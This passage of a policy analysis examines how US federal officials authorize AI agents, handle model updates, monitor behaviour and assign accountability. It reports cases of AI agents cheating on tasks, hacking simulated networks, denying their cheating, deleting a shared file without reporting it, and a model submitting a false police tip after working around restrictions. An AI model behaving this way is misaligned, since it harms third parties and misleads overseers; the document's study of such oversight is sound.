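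The auditors promised under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence will probably be further from the agent's daily work. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. An audit against those standards might show whether a company tests each model before release and acts on the results, but it would not give an error rate for any federal use.

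*The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a new process between the White House and AI companies that could affect how the companies develop advanced models. Many details of the process remain confidential. An authorizing official could still receive a confidential finding, since officials routinely handle secrets, but someone inside the government would have to send it.

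The official may ask for any of this material, and the system owner can download a system card in a minute. The Defense Department's advisory guide on AI security also calls for evidence about a model's origin and training, which a card could partly supply. However, the official has to know what to ask for. An official choosing a model for an agent with access to a Secret database would want to see the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of attack attempts by eight models, with its caveats, but might sign the authorization without learning that the comparison exists.

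### Whether more documents lead to better decisions

An experienced official could object that packages are already too long to read. Adding a system card, an assessor's report and an audit might only produce more pages that go unread, and preparing them would lengthen a process that Courtney says already takes three to six months or longer. Better evidence will also not help if officials approve systems for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.

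The FedRAMP case supports this objection. The reviewers stated in writing exactly what they did not know, and FedRAMP still authorized the product. GAO had found earlier that agencies' own reviews were sometimes poor, and FedRAMP had approved many of the resulting packages despite missing details. The warning on GCC High left each agency to examine the package, but ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff to do so. FedRAMP itself is down to about two dozen employees.

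The evidence had so little effect partly because a refusal in 2024 would have disrupted work across the government. The Justice Department had been using GCC High since 2020, and other agencies and defense contractors had followed. The Justice official who had made the original decision also pressed FedRAMP to finish, and she stands by her evaluation. An official who has accepted a risk has a personal reason to defend that decision, which is another argument for getting the evidence to the official before the first signature.

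Information did change decisions elsewhere. The Army said it fixed NGC2 after Chiulli's memo, which identified specific defects while the system was still a prototype. The classified review of Grok deterred some parts of the Defense Department from using it, according to The Wall Street Journal. GSA kept Grok off its own AI platform for federal employees, largely because of safety concerns, even after officials there were told to add xAI's logo to the website. The Defense Department later put Grok on GenAI.mil. Agencies can reach different decisions about the same model, so such evidence influences officials but does not determine what they decide.

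These cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. Reporters wrote about them because someone inside the government was alarmed enough to talk, and people rarely leak memos about packages that an official read carefully and approved. A better study would take a random set of authorizations, give some of the officials a short summary of behavioral tests, and compare their decisions and the conditions they set with those of the other officials. Without such a study, the cases suggest that a specific finding helps most when it arrives early, while the official can still require fixes or refuse authorization.

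That favors a short document over a long one. For the logistics agent, a single page could cover:

- what the agent's account can change, and the worst that could happen if it misused that access
- how it did on the headquarters' own tasks, including the nine false deliveries in 600 practice requests
- what the developer and outside assessors have reported about the same version of the model
- what nobody has tested

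Most of the material for this page already exists, so preparing it should take days, not months. A system owner has the most reason to leave the last item vague. In the GCC High review, missing information delayed the approval but did not prevent it, which gives suppliers little reason to provide it. The Defense Department's weapons safety standard handles this better, because it treats skipped software analysis as a high risk that a more senior official must accept. An agency could apply the same rule to an agent that nobody has tested on its real work. The headquarters would then have to run the tests or explain to a general why it had not.

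## Whether an acceptance stays valid when the model changes

The one-page summary for the logistics agent would describe one version of a model, with certain permissions, doing one job. The vendor may replace that version within months, and the headquarters may give the agent more work. The authorization formally stays in force until it expires or the official withdraws it. But the official accepted the risk of the old arrangement, and federal rules differ on which changes require a review of the new one.

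### The rules on change

In its tailoring guide, DoD expects that adding a model to an authorized system will typically not require a new authorization. Cybersecurity staff first use the Assess Only route to check that the model brings no unacceptable cybersecurity risk, and the authorizing official then makes the final decision. DoD adds that a system should need a new authorization if its "risk posture" changes. An official could fairly read that phrase to include behavior, but the check is for security problems. A new version would therefore pass if staff found no such problems, even if it falsely marked more fuel deliveries as complete than the previous version did.

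Civilian agencies have a broader rule, though only for high-impact AI outside national security systems. Vought requires each impact assessment to explain how the agency will reassess the system after a "significant modification." The term covers any update to the AI or its conditions of use that changes its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading, as well as any significant change of context, scope or purpose. An agency may not know that its old test results are misleading until it repeats the tests, but a separate duty to monitor for changes after deployment helps with this. Vought does not say whether the person who accepted the risk must sign again, but the signature is part of the assessment, so an agency that updates the assessment has good reason to get a new signature.

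Ongoing authorization replaces the end date with repeated decisions. Dempsey, Ross and Stine (2014), in *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization*, give NIST's two conditions for it. The system must already have an initial authorization based on a complete review, and the agency must monitor all its safeguards often and rigorously enough. The official then reviews the evidence on a schedule, for example weekly for systems with the highest security rating and monthly for those with the lowest. Each time, the official either affirms that the risk is still acceptable or asks for further action on it. Dempsey and colleagues stress that the official remains responsible for explicitly understanding and accepting the risk.

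Some events call for an immediate review, including new missions, significant changes to the system, crossing a threshold the agency has set, and a new authorizing official. If an event pushes the risk above what the agency tolerates, the official can order a complete reauthorization or one limited to the problem. The examples of significant changes include a new or upgraded application, which could describe a model update. However, such a change counts as significant only if it is likely to affect the system's "security state," and a model can become less reliable without affecting its servers' security.

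The Defense Department's version, continuous authorization to operate, requires continuous monitoring and active cyber defense, which is the ability to respond to attacks as they happen. The department's 2022 memorandum adds the use of an approved design for DevSecOps, a way of building software that runs automated security checks on every change. None of these three conditions measures how a model behaves. In July 2025 the department still had to write the criteria for AI systems, and it expected its chief digital and AI officer and the system owners to set thresholds for how well a model must work.

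### What a new version can change

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent assigned to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The results below are averages over 25 scenarios.

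| Company | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |

The estimates are rough. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, and the Google models may differ in size and price as well as age. Still, an office that stayed with Google but switched models might see the rate of cheating double or fall by more than half.

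These rates come from tasks that give an agent an opportunity to cheat, so they do not carry over directly to fuel deliveries. The logistics agent falsely marks about 30 deliveries complete each month. If the ratios between the rates did carry over, a change as large as the upgrade from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would cut that to about 9. One as large as the change from Gemini 4 Neon to Hydrogen would raise it to about 70, which the official who accepted 30 never considered.

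A few updates that barely change a model's behavior give an official only weak evidence about the next one. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates from AISI's cybersecurity tests of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for its successor GPT-5.5, and 12.6 percent for the later GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences that small could be chance. But in AISI's simulated hacking exercises, the next model, GPT-6 Astra, tried to attack outsiders more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to do so in most runs, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did.

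One likely reason is post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes how an already trained model behaves. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts and found that they took them at rates from zero to 13.9 percent, varying sharply with the style of post-training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to the same base model that underlies V3, which took shortcuts less often. A vendor can redo post-training and release the result under nearly the same name.

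A new version can also be better in one respect and worse in another. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model resisted prompt injection at least as well as Opus 5. In longer conversations, it handled requests about biological weapons better than its predecessor but handled requests about tracking and surveillance worse. The lower rate of cheating could make the new version a good choice for the logistics headquarters, which mostly worries about false deliveries, but it might be a bad choice for a department where an employee could ask the assistant to build a profile of a former spouse.

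The amount of harm a model can do may also change between versions. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), three OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, attacked a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last run. If an official accepted the risk because tight permissions limited the possible damage, that limit might hold against one version but not against another that can find its own way past it.

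### Changes that leave the model alone

Instructions are the easiest thing to change, and few offices would treat rewording them as a change to the system. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a test of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which the strictest instructions against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. In four models, however, instructions against cheating increased it. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. The contractor in the logistics example reworded the agent's instructions after nine false deliveries and carried on. The new wording may have solved the problem, made it worse, or replaced it with another that nobody was checking for.

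An agent's surroundings can also change its behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. The effect persisted on a new problem with no record of earlier work, where 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. The experiments encouraged shortcuts because the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count. Many offices also reward whatever passes a check. If the headquarters connects a second agent to the deliveries database, the first may start to behave differently even though nobody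 has changed it.

New connections and permissions mainly affect how much harm a mistake can do. In the four accidental break-ins that Anthropic examined in September, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access. If that had been true, the same conduct would have harmed nobody. In the logistics case, suppose the headquarters lets the agent approve fuel requests as well as draft them. The agent would confuse two battalions as often as before, but no planner would see the request before the fuel leaves.

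New users and tasks can make the old measurements irrelevant. The veterans' assistant gets one appeal deadline in 400 wrong, but if the agency lets it answer questions about survivors' benefits, the agency has no measured error rate for those answers. Vought's definition of a significant modification covers a large expansion like this, and so does NIST's trigger for new missions. Both work less well when use expands gradually, as when employees start asking an assistant about something new without anyone deciding that they should.

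### What monitoring would have to report

The model itself is a poor source for such a report. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the five models AISI tested would not admit to cheating when asked. Records are more useful. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the evaluator METR, includes 25 incidents that involved both overreach and deception. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. Logs would not show a wrong answer that an employee copied into a memo, so people also have to check a sample of the finished work.

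For the logistics agent, a monthly report to the official could give:

- the version of the model and the instructions in use, with the date of each change
- any tool, permission or connected agent added since the last report
- who uses the agent, and for what
- how many deliveries it marked complete that planners found were not
- how the current version did on a fixed set of test requests

The last item gives warning of a bad update before planners find the consequences. The headquarters could keep the 600 practice requests and rerun them on each new version. It should keep them private, as Gray Swan does with its test items, so that no vendor trains a model on them. Suppose the old version's true rate of false deliveries is 1.5 percent, or 9 in 600, and the official sets a threshold of 16 false deliveries. An update that leaves the rate unchanged will reach the threshold by chance about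 2 percent of the time. One that doubles the rate will reach it about 70 percent of the time. With 1,200 requests and a threshold of 28, the test would catch more than 90 percent of updates that double the rate, with about as few false alarms.

Not every change needs the official's attention. The table compares existing rules with a workable set of triggers. The rules on reviews apply to systems under ongoing authorization.

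| Change | Existing rules | Possible trigger for a fresh decision |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Security check at the Defense Department; reassessment of high-impact AI if the change is significant | The new version fails the fixed test |
| New instructions or connected agents | Review or reassessment only if someone judges the change significant | The agent fails the fixed test under the new arrangement |
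| New tool or permission | Review if the change is significant for security | The agent could now do worse or irreversible harm |
| New users or tasks | Review for new missions; reassessment of high-impact AI if its scope changes significantly | Mistakes in the new work could seriously harm someone |
| More failures in operation than the agency allows | Immediate review | Always, with the task suspended until the official decides |
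| New authorizing official | Immediate review | Always, since the new official has not yet accepted anything |

### The cost of re-authorizing every update

An agency that treated each update as a new system would often be using a model that its vendor had already improved, because authorization can take months. If the new version would have cut false deliveries from 30 a month to 9, a three-month delay would mean 63 more false deliveries at the headquarters. An agency that waited to replace Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 would have kept a model that was far more prone to attack outsiders. Vendors also retire old versions, so an agency can't always keep using one, and the Defense Department could not meet its 30-day target for new models.

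This is a decisive objection to requiring a full reauthorization for every update, but a weak one to testing every update, because checking 600 results at a minute each takes ten hours. An agency also cannot skip the test by assuming that newer models are safer, given GPT-6 Astra's results in the hacking exercises.

The official could instead write the authorization document to cover any version of the model that stays below 16 false deliveries on the fixed test, with the listed permissions, users and tasks. The team would only have to notify the official of an update within those limits, but an update outside them would require a new decision. Dempsey and colleagues already allow a review limited to the event that prompted it, so that decision need not repeat the whole process. The headquarters could also give the new version a tenth of the requests for the first week. DoD points out that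 containers, which package software so that it can move between machines, let a team return to an earlier model if the new one performs badly.

Such a range works only if the agency knows when the model is updated. A vendor that hosts the model may be able to change it overnight. NSPM-11 already requires national security agencies to prevent this, but a civilian agency would have to put a similar term in its contract.

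A range also covers only what someone thought to measure. A test of fuel deliveries would not have shown that a new version could break into a well-defended network. The official should therefore reopen the decision when outside tests show that a model can do much more than before, even if its deliveries look the same.

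## Who answers when an authorized model fails

Even a carefully limited authorization will sometimes cover a model that fails. If the logistics agent marks a fuel delivery complete that never arrived, and trucks run dry on the road, people will want someone to answer for it. They could mean any of four things:

- Explanation: the official tells superiors, investigators or the public what he or she knew and why that justified signing.
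- Loss of the authorization: the system stops running, or runs only under tighter conditions.
- Personal discipline: the official receives a reprimand or loses the post.
- Compensation: the people harmed get money, or a correction such as a reopened appeal.

A signature shows investigators whom to ask for an explanation. Whether the other three follow depends on politics, the size of the harm, and laws that Congress wrote long before agencies used AI.

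### After three earlier decisions

HealthCare.gov, the federal website for buying health insurance, opened on October 1, 2013, before its security tests were finished. In a memo dated September 27, staff at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) had warned the agency's head, Marilyn Tavenner, that the partial testing "constitutes a risk that must be accepted and mitigated," according to CBS News. They added that the untested parts created enough uncertainty to count as a high risk. Tavenner signed a six-month authorization. ABC News' *Memo Warns of 'Security Risks' With Health Exchange* (2013) lists her conditions, which included a dedicated security team, weekly tests and a full test of the controls within 60 to 90 days.

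This acceptance of risk looked reasonable on paper, with a written warning, an end date and conditions, but the officials involved disagreed about it. Teresa Fryer, the chief information security officer at CMS, told congressional investigators that she had recommended denying the authorization on September 20, according to the House Oversight Committee, whose Republican majority opposed the health law. Henry Chao, the project leader, was one of two officials who signed the memo recommending approval. He later said that he would have mentioned certain risks if he had known of them, and that Fryer had written the memo (Nextgov's *HealthCare.gov launched with security risks, documents show* (2013)). If Chao was right, Fryer drafted a recommendation she disagreed with, and Chao signed it without knowing of some risks that she knew about.

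Congress got its explanation through hearings, interviews and letters. One letter to Tavenner, reproduced by Vote Smart (2014), describes an official's signature as certifying that testing showed the system met NIST's guidelines. That is stricter than the RMF, which lets an official sign for a system with known weaknesses. Nobody withdrew the authorization. Later tests went well, and Fryer told the committee that she would recommend a new authorization when the current one expired, according to Security Magazine's *HealthCare.gov Reportedly Passes Security Testing*. GAO still concluded in September 2014 that the health department had taken too much risk, though department officials said that independent firms had completed the testing with no serious warnings open, according to ThinkAdvisor's *HHS took too much security risk when it launched HealthCare.gov* (2014). Tavenner stayed in her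 post until early 2015.

In 2014, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the records of federal employees, was running 11 of its 47 systems without a valid authorization. No official had a current acceptance of risk to defend for those systems. The Washington Times (2015) reports that investigators recommended shutting such systems down, but that the director, Katherine Archuleta, kept them running. Two of them handled background checks, and another was in Archuleta's own office.

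Intruders then stole the personnel records of 4.2 million people. A second theft exposed the background checks of about 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million, according to SecurityWeek. At a June 2015 hearing, the committee's chairman complained that Archuleta had blamed the hackers and held nobody personally responsible (House Oversight Committee's *OPM Data Breach Part II* (2015)). Archuleta and her chief information officer, Donna Seymour, both resigned afterward (Biometric Update's *House Oversight Committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model*). In a later report quoted by CyberScoop, the committee's majority listed the failure to keep authorizations current among the signs of "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology." Democrats on the committee put more emphasis on the role of the contractors from whom attackers had stolen some of the records.

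Compensation took seven years. In 2022 a federal judge approved a $63 million settlement, mostly funded by the government, for people who could prove a financial loss. That is less than $3 for each person whose background check was exposed. The victims could sue only because the Privacy Act allows claims for actual damages when an agency intentionally or willfully mishandles personal records.

The third official, Aram Moghaddassi, was chief information officer of the Social Security Administration. On July 15, 2025, he provisionally authorized a cloud copy of the agency's master file of personal data. He wrote, "I have determined the business need is higher than the security risk," and accepted "all risks" of putting the copy into operation. NPR (2025) saw the memo, and a House Judiciary Committee (2026) hearing record includes a press account of it. Charles Borges, the agency's chief data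 officer, filed a complaint about the copy that August. Borges recorded that Moghaddassi had worked at the agency as an engineer for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting group, before becoming its chief information officer in June (EFF's *Whistleblower Disclosure to Congress* (2025)). A Breached.company timeline based on the disclosure adds that a career official had circulated a form rating the request as "very high risk."

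The agency rejects the complaint. It says the data stayed in a long-standing, walled-off environment (SiliconANGLE's *Whistleblower says DOGE copied Social Security data to insecure cloud environment* (2025)), and its lawyer reported no known compromise. In January 2026 the Justice Department told a court that DOGE staff had mishandled Social Security data, which Whistleblower Network News' *DOJ Court Filing Validates Social Security Whistleblower's Claims* presents as partial confirmation. But Borges said in an interview carried by WGBH that the filing concerned something different from his allegation. He resigned three days after making his complaint, alleging retaliation. No disciplinary action against Moghaddassi has become public.

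By accepting "all risks", Moghaddassi made his acceptance as broad as possible without showing that he understood any particular risk. He also risked nothing himself, since identity theft would harm the people in the file. An official who wrote the same sentence about the logistics agent would have formally accepted the risk of false deliveries, even without having heard of them.

The concern in these security cases was stolen data. No model gave a wrong answer or exceeded its instructions, so the cases cannot show what would happen to an official who authorized a model that did. Three famous cases also cannot show how often officials suffer for an ordinary bad decision. But the same officials sign the same kind of authorization for AI systems, and in these cases the consequences matched the visible damage more closely than the quality of the decision. Tavenner went ahead despite incomplete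 tests and kept her job for more than a year, while Archuleta lost hers after a theft that affected millions. If a model gave veterans wrong deadlines, the errors would reach them one at a time and might never add up to an event that forces anyone to resign.

### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

The health service of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets staff use two chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patients' health information. Clinicians use them for tasks such as writing patient records. The VA's inspector general began a review in October 2025 and warned of a patient safety risk in January 2026. The final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, came out on June 11, 2026.

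*VA's AI Tools Lack Patient Safety Oversight, Watchdog Warns* reports that the health service authorized the tools without coordinating with the National Center for Patient Safety, its own body for preventing medical harm. The service also had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The VA Office of Inspector General warned that without one, the service had no feedback loop and could not detect patterns of error. Neither tool could search the web, so its medical knowledge could be out of date.

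The inspector general found a risk but no injured patient, which is only mildly reassuring because the same gap limits VA's ability to find one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tool drops an allergy from one patient summary in 2,000, and 10,000 clinicians each use it for 500 summaries a year. That makes 2,500 dangerous summaries, but about 78 percent of the clinicians won't receive one that year, and most of the others will see a single case and may take it for a fluke. Unless someone is in a position to see the pattern, nobody can explain or correct it.

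VA's press secretary answered the January warning by saying that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that the appropriate staff always make decisions about care (FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*). In effect, this makes the clinician responsible. That is fair for one summary that a doctor could have checked, but it works badly for the 2,500, because each doctor answers for one patient and none of them chose the tool or could have measured its error rate.

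No mission owner had to answer for VA's two general chat tools either. Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that VA had not designated them as high-impact AI, even though they were used clinically. M-25-21's requirement for an impact assessment and a signature therefore did not apply. The security process had cleared the tools, but no named person had to accept the clinical risk. According to FedScoop, a separate tool that drafts clinical notes, still in a pilot, seemed to have more governance in place.

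The inspector general made three recommendations, and there is no public sign that VA withdrew either tool. The review did produce an explanation, even without a data breach or an identified victim. Explanation is the one kind of accountability, of the four, that inspectors general can provide for model behavior under existing rules, if they choose to review it.

### A false tip in a murder case

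On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to the Philadelphia police department's site on unsolved murders, and the department had authorized nothing. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. A filter discarded the message as spam before it reached detectives (Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026)).

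Anthropic told the police about the event on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after it happened. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable and said such "cases involve real victims, grieving families" (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)).

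Two days later the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers this and other cases, some of them on US government websites. In one, the model submitted forms to a government site, which Anthropic did not name, when it should have stopped first. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

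The delay matters more than the tip, which did no known damage. Only Anthropic had the records that could connect the message to a model. The police had only a message marked as spam, and if the filter had let it through, detectives might have spent days on a tip that no person had sent. For 81 days, any explanation depended on Anthropic finding the event in its own logs and choosing to report it.

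No federal official had signed an authorization for this exercise, but an official could easily sign one for an agent that does something similar. Under Circular A-130, an authorizing official accepts risk to other organizations as well as to the agency, though those organizations have no part in the decision and may not hear of it. If the logistics agent sent a false shortage report to a state's emergency office, the state would need to learn quickly that a machine had sent it and whose machine it was. An authorization for any agent that can contact people outside the agency could require the system owner to notify those affected within a few days of finding such an event. It could also require the agent to identify itself, so that recipients would not have to guess who sent a message.

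### Authorizations withdrawn and incidents reported

No federal official appears to have publicly withdrawn an authorization because of how a model behaved. The General Services Administration refused to add Grok to its platform, but that was not a withdrawal. The Defense Department broke with Anthropic over limits on use. Officials may have acted without public notice, since agencies rarely publish authorization documents and an office can replace a bad model without changing the authorization. In the Defense Department, a model has no authorization of its own, so the official would have to suspend the whole system or order the team to remove the model.

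Reports of failures would make such decisions more likely, but the main federal reporting rule was written for security. FISMA counts an event as an incident if it threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority." It also counts violations, or imminent threats of violation, of law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. Agencies must report incidents to a federal response center and tell Congress about a major one within seven days of having good reason to think it happened.

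It is plainly an incident when hidden instructions make an agent email out someone's file. It is almost certainly not an incident when an assistant gives a false appeal deadline, because the assistant had lawful authority to answer and broke no policy. The records agent that closes hundreds of requests without checking is harder to classify, because its account had permission but the closures may violate public records law, and would violate any agency policy against them. An agency could therefore bring much of an agent's conduct under the present rule by writing the agent's limits into its security policy. If the policy forbids closing a request without a recorded check, an unchecked closure becomes a violation that staff have to report.

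The joint guidance from NIST and two security agencies has a category for AI agents that take significant actions without being instructed to, but the guidance is voluntary. M-25-21 requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI, but it does not appear to require them to report each failure to anyone outside the agency.

Congress is considering duties for developers. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which its sponsor has since revised, defines a "critical safety incident" to include theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of the model. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if that materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic might have argued that none of this describes a web form filled in by one of its smaller models. A definition focused on catastrophes will exclude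 most failures that a federal office would want to hear about.

Europe's experience suggests that even a binding duty to report incidents can fail when its scope is unclear. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute attributes this partly to legal uncertainty about what the duty covers.

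### Suing the official or the government

A veteran who loses back pay because of a false deadline cannot recover it from the official who authorized the assistant. The Westfall Act of 1988 makes federal employees immune from ordinary negligence claims over anything they do within the scope of their jobs. Once the Attorney General certifies that the employee was acting within that scope, the United States replaces the employee as defendant. Earlier that year, the Supreme Court had limited the immunity to acts involving discretion, and Congress removed that limit within months by passing the act. The immunity does not cover claims that an employee violated the Constitution, but the Supreme Court has made those claims very hard to bring in new settings.

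The United States can be sued only where Congress has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows claims for the negligence of government employees, roughly as if the government were a private person. A model is not an employee, so the injured person has to find an employee who was careless in choosing, testing or supervising it. This is a legal version of the difficulty Thompson called the problem of many hands.

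The act's most important exception here protects discretionary functions. Under the Supreme Court's two-part test in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the exception covers a decision if no law or policy dictated what the employee had to do and the choice was of a kind that involves public policy, such as weighing safety against cost. Deciding whether an AI system's benefits justify its remaining risk fits that description well, so the exception very probably covers a poor judgment by an official who read the evidence.

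The family in *Berkovitz* sued after their infant son caught polio from a vaccine. The court let the suit continue because they alleged that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving required test data, and an agency has no discretion to skip a mandatory step. By analogy, a program office that put a high-impact model into service without the testing M-25-21 requires might expose the government to a claim, although government lawyers would argue that an internal memorandum creates no duty toward the public.

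The more precisely an agency's rules require tests of a model's behavior, the easier it becomes to sue the government when someone skips one. If the Defense Department's Barrier Removal Board waives a test, the decision to proceed without it becomes discretionary again, which weakens an injured person's claim.

Even a skipped test would not help the veteran much, because another exception bars claims that arise from misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court applied that exception to a home buyer who had relied on a careless federal appraisal. A wrong date from a federal assistant looks similar. The veteran could ask to be paid anyway because the government misled her, but the Court rejected that argument in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder, had asked a federal employee how much he could earn without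 losing his disability pension. He got outdated information, earned too much and lost six months of payments. The Court held that bad advice cannot entitle anyone to money that Congress has not authorized.

The hypothetical failures from earlier sections face different obstacles.

| Failure | Main obstacle to suing the government | Another remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant gives a veteran a false deadline | Misrepresentation exception | The VA secretary may grant relief for administrative error |
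| Agent closes public records requests without checking | Usually no financial loss to claim | A suit to make the agency process the request |
| Employee profiles a former spouse | The employee probably acted outside the job | A suit against the employee, who would then have no Westfall immunity |
| Targeting aid leads to a strike on a foreign farmer | Exceptions for combat and for claims arising abroad | Condolence payments at the Defense Department's discretion |

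The only individual at real financial risk is the employee who abused the assistant in the misuse case, not the official who authorized it. The other remedies mostly depend on whether an agency is willing to admit a mistake. For a benefits assistant, the most useful compensation may be something the agency arranges before launch. The agency could keep a copy of every answer about deadlines and promise, as far as the law allows, to treat a late appeal as timely if the veteran relied on a wrong answer. The official could make that promise a condition of the authorization. Vought's memorandum already requires agencies using high-impact AI to give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

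### Suing the company

A person harmed by a model might sue its developer instead, and a developer that sold the model to the government would look to the government contractor defense. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), another Supreme Court case. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned after a crash at sea because he could not get out through an escape hatch that opened outward against the water. His father sued the manufacturer over the design. The Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three things are true:

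1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

A general-purpose model sold to everyone fits the first condition poorly, since no official specified how to train it. A model fits better when the government asks for particular behavior, as Hegseth did when he demanded models without limits on lawful military use. If a company removed a refusal on the department's written instructions, and the model then did something it would otherwise have refused, the company could say that the government had chosen the feature that caused the harm. Lower courts disagree about whether the defense also protects suppliers of civilian agencies.

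The third condition could help authorizing officials. The Court included it because a supplier would otherwise have a reason to withhold warnings that might make it lose the contract. A developer that wants the defense should therefore tell the agency about known failures, in writing and before the sale, and an official could ask for that document. But the condition covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so it gives the supplier no reason to look for new ones.

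A draft bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, would make developers answer more directly. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The bill comes from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, who published an outline on November 19 that stressed safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The text followed on December 2.

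The false tip fits such a rule almost perfectly, because the model acted on its own and the police had no relationship with Anthropic. The false deadline fits less well, because the veteran was using the assistant and so may not count as a third party, and because a court might not treat a wrong answer as an action. The bill is therefore better suited to misalignment than to error. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, so even if it were signed in January 2027, it would have little effect before the middle of 2028.

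In national security work, the draft might conflict with NSPM-11's rule that companies need the government's approval for material changes to a model. A developer could then be liable for conduct it had found and was waiting for permission to fix. Congress could resolve this by shifting the liability to the government starting the day an agency rejects a fix. That would also give the authorizing official a clear event to record.

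Other bills would also widen liability. The CLAIM Act, proposed by Rep. Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A 2025 Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, covers both developers and "deployers." The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* describes a deployer as a "person" who uses or operates an AI product for personal or commercial use or for use by a third party. Courts generally presume that "person" in a federal statute excludes the federal government, so an agency that deployed a model badly would probably not be a deployer.

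### Whether personal exposure would improve decisions

The strongest reason to change the rules is that an official who accepts a risk on behalf of millions of people risks very little personally. If Chao had expected to answer personally for the HealthCare.gov memo, he might have read it more skeptically or asked Fryer what she thought. Writing "all risks" would have been reckless if Moghaddassi had faced even a modest penalty for an undiscovered danger.

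Making officials pay damages would be a poor way to achieve this. Suppose the veterans' assistant leads to 100 missed appeals a year and each costs a veteran $6,000. The total is $600,000, more than twice what a senior official earns. Suppose also that the phone line it replaces caused 200 missed appeals a year. The public is better off with the assistant, but an official who had to pay for its mistakes, and not for those of the phone line, would refuse it at almost any error rate.

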